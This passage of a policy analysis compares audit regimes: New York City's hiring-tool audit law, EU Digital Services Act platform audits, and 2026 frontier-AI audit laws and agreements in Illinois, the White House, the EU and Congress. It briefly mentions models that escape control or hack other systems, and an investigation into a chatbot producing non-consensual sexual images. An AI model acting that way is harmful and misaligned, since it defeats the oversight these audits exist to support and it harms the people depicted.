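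The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age, which was the issue in the first case of biased hiring software that federal regulators settled, in 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some historical data if they disclose this. Above all, the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

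### Employers can rule themselves out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. By the city's definition, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose one employer gives Tallis's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and the CV and interview 30 per cent each. That employer needs an audit. Another employer uses the same model but gives each factor a third of the weight, so it doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer that says it is exempt.

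For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have used one but decided that the law didn't cover it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

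The study was done only months after enforcement began, and its sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may be different elsewhere or today. The students may also have missed some reports, since employers put them anywhere from a page footer to a list of careers questions. Employers' replies revealed two more reports. But an ordinary applicant is unlikely to find a report that trained students can't find in half an hour.

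### Few bad results among the published ones

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Either nearly all the tools treated groups fairly evenly, or employers posted the good results and withheld the bad ones.

There is decent evidence that some employers withheld results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

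Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. But a published ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case. Suppose hiding a bad report carries a 2 per cent chance of a full year's fine, and publishing it raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement, the amount in the 2023 age case, by five percentage points. Hiding the report then costs $10,950 on average and publishing it costs $18,250, so the employer does better by hiding it. The city could reverse this by raising the chance of that fine above about 3.3 per cent.

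Unravelling therefore stops here too, because applicants don't know whether a missing report means a hidden audit or none at all.

The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law's main effect may be to make employers pause to measure what their software does. But an employer that goes back to human recruiters could discriminate more or less than before, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

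### One problem or seventeen?

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance checks inaccurate. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits.

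According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This was predictable because enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In January 2026 DLA Piper, a law firm, warned employers that they might face stricter enforcement. Both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement, and DCI Consulting is one of three firms that together produced more than half of the published audits. More inspections would make it riskier to hide a report, but employers would still have the discretion to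 decide that the law doesn't cover them.

### Europe's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies much less room to exempt themselves. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, decides which services qualify. Under Article 37, the company running each service must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

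The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, or sell it any in the 12 months after. It also can't audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company can replace its auditor whenever it likes. Facebook's 2019 settlement was stricter, because Facebook needed the American regulator's consent to replace its privacy assessor.

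For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific improvements. The company then has a month to say how it will make them or to justify refusing.

Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report, its response and its own assessment of the risks its service creates. It may remove confidential information from the published versions, along with material whose release could weaken security or harm users. But it must send the complete reports to the Commission and a national regulator and explain the cuts, so it can't use redactions to hide a finding from them.

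It is unclear how much companies have redacted. Google (2025) labelled the published response to its audit a "Non-Confidential Version", but readers can't tell from that label how much is missing. The two most detailed reviews of the audits, Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), did not measure the redactions. Holznagel mainly criticises the auditors for work they never did.

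### Many negative verdicts, mostly on specific duties

EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the world's largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in the first round in late 2024. EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

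KPMG, which was therefore partly reviewing its own work, compared the results of the first two rounds:

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall verdict | 84% | 83% |

A service can meet most of its duties and still get a negative overall verdict, because one failure is normally enough. If a service had 40 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each, with each failure independent of the others, it would have about a 92 per cent chance of failing at least one.

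In the second round, auditors gave a negative overall verdict to 19 of the 23 services whose owners were paying them. This is strong evidence that auditors sometimes deliver bad news to paying clients. Publication may have encouraged this candour, but measuring its effect would require a comparable set of confidential audits.

The negative findings were concentrated in duties that an auditor can check against a record. In the second round, 43 per cent of services failed the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the service had decided and how to challenge the decision. Only 5 per cent got a negative opinion on properly identifying the risks their service creates, and 9 per cent on taking adequate measures against those risks. Auditors gave no opinion on risk identification for 18 per cent of services, and no opinion on the measures for 17 per cent.

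The services may have been better at assessing risk than at sending notifications. But auditors can also defend a negative opinion more easily when a notification is missing than when they must argue that a company underestimated the harm its recommendations do to teenagers.

The apparent improvement between the rounds is also uncertain. The percentages for duties leave out those on which auditors gave no opinion. If one auditor finds ten failures among 100 duties and the next gives no opinion on five of those failures, the failure rate falls from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent (5 of 95), although the service hasn't changed. The second round also included four services that had never been audited.

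*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the early reports from the third round on 1 December 2026, while companies were still publishing the rest. One report suggests that an auditor can hold its position against a client. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found that Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row.

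### The company defines "timely"

Many of the DSA's duties use words that a company and a regulator could interpret very differently. Platforms must decide on complaints in a "timely" way, for example, and suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. An auditor has to decide what these words require before it can say whether a platform complied.

When EY audited Facebook, it mostly let the platform's owner, Meta, decide how to interpret the law. EY copied the text of the law as its audit standard and added "management's definition" where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, which is appended to the report, EY will not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel found no place in the report where EY called Meta's interpretation inadequate.

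The auditor was therefore checking whether Facebook had followed its own reading of the law. Managers had also written the criteria for PwC's earlier assessments of the company's privacy programme. One reasonable defence is that accountants aren't judges, and the Commission had issued little guidance by the first round of audits. But a company can pass such an audit by choosing an easy definition.

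EY also left the most important technology largely unexamined. In its report on YouTube, it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, including the system that recommends videos. It did read some of the code and documents, and confirmed that the main factors the system used matched YouTube's public description. This showed that the description was accurate, but not whether the recommendations were harmful.

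FTI was somewhat more ambitious in its audit of X. The law required "clear" and "plain" terms of service, so FTI ran readability tests and disclosed which benchmark it had used, which lets readers dispute the choice. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law for themselves will sometimes disagree, but he thinks their disagreements could help regulators and courts settle what the law requires.

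### No opinion where the regulator is investigating

Auditors were most cautious about the duties the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen, so they could not know enough to reach a conclusion.

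An auditor who declares a company compliant just before the Commission fines it could face embarrassment and lawsuits. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a duty for this reason, and EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Any audit involves some risk that someone else knows more, and an auditor can always state its conclusion on the evidence it has and warn that other evidence may exist.

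FTI did give opinions on duties the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to risks such as the spread of illegal content. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but didn't provide it. X then rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

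For the second round of audits, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG's figures, X no longer had any negative ratings for individual duties. BDO still gave X a negative overall verdict because of the number of investigations. EY faced the same difficulty at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall verdict.

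X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some European audit rules require companies to rotate them. But of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. An auditor thinking about its next contract could easily conclude that FTI had lost a client because of its candour.

### Did the Commission agree with the auditors?

The auditors' opinions are hard to compare with the Commission's decisions because auditors often give no opinion on duties under investigation. In the clearest case, KPMG gave no opinion in the first round on whether AliExpress had properly assessed and reduced the risks its service created. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing in these same duties with regard to illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching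 the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that, among other failings, AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products.

An auditor could probably have checked whether there were enough reviewers by comparing the number of suspect products with the number they could handle. KPMG didn't wrongly approve AliExpress, but a shopper who read its audit would have learned nothing about the failure that led to the largest fine yet under the DSA.

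The Commission had fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million a few months earlier, according to Corder (2026). Temu had not published its first audit by December 2025, so readers had no auditor's opinion to compare with the regulator's.

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for breaches of transparency rules that it had been investigating since 2023. It had not yet decided whether X had also broken the rules on assessing and reducing risks, so FTI's most serious findings remained untested. X is trying to overturn the fine, and the American government has joined its effort, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Such pressure gives the Commission a reason to move slowly, and auditors who wait for its decisions may then stay silent for years.

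### What readers found, and what they couldn't fix

The two laws differ most in who decides that an audit is due:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | In practice, the employer | The Commission |
| Missing reports | Unknown: 373 of 391 employers had none that researchers could find | 2 of 25 services, as of December 2025 |
| What counts as failing? | The law doesn't say | Breaking any of dozens of duties, some of them vague |
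| Who receives the full report? | Nobody outside the employer, as a rule | The Commission and a national regulator |
| Penalty | Up to $1,500 a day | €550 million in the largest case so far |

The Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated, so anyone can see that Temu's audit is missing. New York has no such list and no central place for employers to post their reports. It could fix both problems cheaply by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to register it, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score. Wright and colleagues similarly recommend a shared repository and a definition based on what the software does.

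Because the audits were published, the public knows that X rejected its auditor's advice and then replaced the auditor, that EY had agreed by contract not to interpret the law, and that one New York audit contained no results by race. Publication also revealed the companies' own definitions. Facebook counts a decision on a complaint as timely if it comes within 72 hours. It treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks the second standard is surprisingly lenient, and regulators and campaigners can now challenge it.

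The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also uses the audits to compare how platforms label paid posts by influencers. The companies' risk assessments have been useful too. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir noticed that X's 2026 assessment treats such images mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

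Most of these discoveries are about the audits themselves and the companies' paperwork. Readers still can't tell from EY's report whether YouTube's recommendations harm children, because EY didn't investigate that. The reports are also so long and repetitive that Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool to help people use them.

The remaining faults need action from the authorities. The Commission could tell auditors that they must give an opinion even on matters the Commission is investigating, and it could set minimum standards for the vaguest duties. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are an encouraging example. Most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines, which also give FTI a firmer basis for criticising Pornhub. Requiring companies to get the Commission's consent before replacing an auditor would make it harder for them to punish a critical one, though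 this would probably need a change in the law.

These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The Commission listed it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to pay for yearly audits of the service and publish them. The audits will cover risks to users and the public in Europe, such as illegal content and harm to children. They would not cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

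## What do the laws and agreements of 2026 ask of AI auditors?

In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that covers the internal models that Europe's platform audits would miss. It requires the largest AI developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a version of the auditor's report. In September the White House persuaded six companies to commit voluntarily to outside audits, and members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. The European Union already had a code of practice that calls for outside testing. These laws and agreements differ most in who can read the full report and whether the auditor must judge a company's safety measures or only check that the company followed its own plan.

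### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York already required safety disclosures from large developers, but not a yearly audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

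Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties, which include following its own framework.

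The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The report must list the audit staff and any conflicts of interest they have. But the law sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client, and a developer can replace a critical auditor after a year.

The law also does not expressly stop an auditor from reviewing a framework it helped to write. But it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and accountants' standards would forbid this. AI auditors have no generally accepted standards yet, so a court may have to decide what the phrase requires of them.

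The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, without redactions. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. This protects trade secrets but leaves less for a second auditor to check later. The law includes no explicit right to interview staff or test models. It protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to auditors.

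Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's report was much broader.

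The weakest part of the law is that state officials who ask for the report get the same redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation, but the law gives them no routine right to one. A developer in Illinois could therefore improperly cut a damaging finding, and the officials responsible for catching this would see only the developer's explanation of the cut. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires companies to send regulators the complete audit report.

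The Illinois General Assembly avoided a weakness of New York City's hiring law, under which the public could not tell who was failing to comply. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check whether a listed company has published an audit. The audit may take a while to appear, because the law sets no date for finishing it and the 30 days for publishing it start only when the developer receives the report.

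A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The smallest company the law covers has $500 million in annual revenue and earns $1 million in about 18 hours. An unfavorable audit doesn't block a model's release, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a case.

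Companies also write the frameworks they have to follow. Suppose Tallis, the invented AI company, promises in its framework to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but only in English. If Tallis runs those tests, the auditor can report that it complied, even if the safeguards fail in every other language. Precise promises are easier to break, so the audit gives Tallis a reason to promise less. Publishing the framework helps, because critics can at least see that Tallis tests only in English.

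### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California and Virginia have begun by regulating auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to set standards for "independent verification organisations", the lawmakers' term for private bodies that audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

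Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California measures, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

These measures don't require any developer to be audited, but they could improve audits under Illinois's law. If California's working groups agree on good standards, Illinois's attorney general could cite them as evidence of what "best practices" are. That would help most with conflicts of interest, which the Illinois law covers in little detail.

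A register is a weaker check than a licence, which an auditor has to earn by showing competence. The ban on unregistered audits also needs a narrow definition of "audit". A broad one might cover uninvited testers like Buolamwini and Gebru, who might not have registered.

### Europe's code: outside tests for a powerful reader

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

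The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it rewards a company for not searching very hard.

The company reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and includes the outside evaluators' own reports as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This is close to what defenders of secrecy recommend, a confidential review by a body that has power over the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is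 higher, and it can restrict or withdraw a model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show its compliance in some other way. The outside evaluators have a narrower job than Illinois's auditors because they test models but don't check whether the company kept its promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, grouping parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws that rely mainly on developers' own disclosures.

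### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops AI through its xAI business. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

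1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

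The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to put the technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

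Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. Companies have to hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The board committees could then review compliance with standards only a few days old, before any auditor has reported. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be assessing its own work.

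Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, to disclose business ties before they start, and to undergo independent quality review.

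Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain if the companies or the government required accreditation. That is a reason to be careful with her remedy, but she describes the gap correctly. Tallis could satisfy the third layer by hiring the consultants who designed its controls and asking them about a single product.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. The findings go mainly to the board committee, which could act on them effectively if its members are willing to overrule managers. But the public might learn only that the company hired an auditor. The accord is also loose enough for OpenAI to present its embedded pilot as meeting its commitments.

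### The government's own review

The government has also arranged to examine models itself. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June, the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 and notes that on its face it is a cybersecurity measure. The administration then discussed a framework for these reviews with the leading companies but declined to publish it.

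On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories included groups that seldom agree, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for national security or confidentiality, but argued that it must disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

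The signatories also worried that if only the largest companies have seen the framework, they can prepare for the review and influence its rules in ways smaller competitors can't. Meanwhile, Congress is trying to write its own rules without knowing what the administration already does.

The letter's request is modest by the standards of the wider debate on confidentiality, because it covers only the rules, not the government's findings about any model. A rival can't copy a model from a description of the review process. There is a better case for hiding the exact tests and which dangerous abilities the government can detect, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole framework.

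Companies may also not feel free to refuse the voluntary review after June's export controls on two Anthropic models. That makes it more important for outsiders to know what the government asks for. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), by contrast, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called the order an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

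### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI supports the bill. A company that already plans to admit evaluators may prefer a law that makes its rivals do the same.

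The other proposal has much more detail on auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, license independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and submit a plan for measuring risks. The Center would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

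Large developers would have a year to hire a licensed auditor of their choice and would then need an audit every six months. The auditor would have a right to access records, staff and systems, which is broader than the right to "materials" in Illinois. It would have to report any important limits on its access and send its report directly to the Center. If it later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Center.

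The auditor would also have to judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough. In the earlier example, where Tallis tests for biological risks only in English, this auditor would have to confirm that Tallis ran the tests it promised and decide whether testing only in English was adequate.

The draft's definition of "adequate" is very hard to apply. It requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $12.5 billion and the model fails. No auditor can currently tell those two probabilities apart, and the benefits would be nearly as hard to estimate,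 so an auditor who wanted to please a client could reach either verdict in good conscience.

To counter such leniency, the draft would let the Center order extra audits to check earlier findings. The Center would also have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. But injured people could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

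The earlier Tallis example shows how these rules interact. Reporting a fault cost the auditor $1 million on average in lost fees, while hiding it cost $500,000, from a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Suppose immunity removed most of the lawsuits but losing its licence would cost the auditor $15 million. Hiding the fault would then cost $750,000 on average, still less than reporting it. If extra audits doubled the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, hiding it would cost $1.5 million, and the auditor would report it. The Center would therefore need to order such audits often enough for auditors to expect them.

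A developer that refused to hire an auditor or give it access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The draft doesn't list ignoring the auditor's advice as an offence, though the Center could write rules that require corrective action. Another clause may cause trouble because it bars governments from regulating a company using information the company gave the Center in connection with the Center's duties. Those duties include receiving audit reports. The sponsors can hardly have meant to protect audit findings, since the Center can refer them to prosecutors, but they should fix the wording.

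The public would see very little of these audits. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the Center would publish only periodic summaries that combined the results of several audits. With so few frontier developers, a combined summary might still reveal who had done badly, which would tempt the Center to keep it vague.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed another approach in July. He wants advanced models to be tested by an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht.

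An industry body could pay well enough to attract experts, and it could change its tests quickly. But its members would fund it and might prefer tests they could all pass. FINRA is partly protected from this because most American brokers have to join and a federal regulator, the SEC, oversees it. A body that companies could leave after a bad result would need another way to keep them as members.

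Musk suggested in September that competing companies, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models. Rivals would be skilled testers with a good reason to look for faults. But they could exaggerate what they found or agree to go easy on each other, and they would learn a lot about unreleased products.

The companies also disagree about who should be able to stop a release. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which the evaluator could not block a model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

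### The terms compared

The table leaves out California, Virginia, the FRONTIER Act and the standards body because they either don't require audits yet or haven't settled most of these terms.

| | Illinois law | Great American AI Act draft | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from January 2028 | Draft; audits within a year of passage | Voluntary; hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law; published July 2025 |
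| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, from licensed auditors | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Presumably the developer | Not specified | Not specified |
| What does independence mean? | No financial interest in each other; conflicts disclosed | Independence from the AI industry, checked by a government body | Not defined | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
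| Guaranteed access | Necessary materials | Records, staff and systems | None specified | Adequate access, information and time |
| Who gets the report? | The developer; officials get a redacted copy | The government, in full | A board committee | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements |
| What is public? | A summary and a redacted report | Combined summaries only | Nothing required | A summary where necessary |
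| What follows a bad finding? | Possible penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Possible referral to prosecutors | The board committee should see that the company fixes it | Possible fine, restriction or withdrawal under the AI Act |

Under every instrument in the table, the company being audited picks its own auditor. None of them assigns auditors at random, an approach that worked in Gujarat, or requires a regulator's consent to replace an auditor, as Facebook's 2019 settlement did. The federal draft limits the choice the most, but a company could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

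Illinois publishes a report on each company but doesn't routinely show officials the full version. The federal draft would give officials everything and the public almost nothing. Legislators could easily fix both weaknesses by sending the complete report to a regulator and a redacted one to the public, as Europe already does with platform audits.

### What should a law fix, and what should it leave open?

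The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows how to test AI systems very well. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and notes that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required today's tests might force companies to keep running them after they stopped being useful. New York City's impact ratio shows the danger, because auditors must calculate it even where the real problem is age discrimination, which it can't detect.

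Voluntary rules can also start sooner. The accord gave companies about three months to hire an auditor, while Illinois gave them about eighteen. People may speak more openly to an auditor who reports to a board than to one whose report could help an attorney general sue. The accord's signatories left open the option of making its measures law later, and by then auditors would know which ones had worked.

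But a company can abandon a voluntary audit when it most needs one. If Tallis's auditor found a serious fault a week before an important launch, Tallis could narrow the audit, delay the report or end the contract, and might lose only some goodwill. Companies that never signed the accord don't risk even that. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement to fix the faults they find.

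Uncertainty about tests is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave everything else voluntary. Legislators don't need better science to decide that an auditor can't review its own work, that a regulator should get the full report, or that a company can't fire its auditor for reporting a fault. They could set those rules now and let a standards body update the tests. The federal draft takes a similar approach by having auditors propose their own methods and requiring the Center to revoke an auditor's licence if its methods become obsolete.

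The draft would also suspend state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate what happens after a model is released. Illinois's law covers both, so courts might have to decide which parts survive. Illinois has tried to prepare for federal rules by letting developers follow those instead of its own, provided the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict.

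Both the federal audits and the suspension of state laws would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. A short trial makes sense while testing methods are changing quickly. But developers would have up to a year before their first audit, so each might undergo only about four audits before the law expired, and most of what auditors learned would be in reports the public couldn't read.
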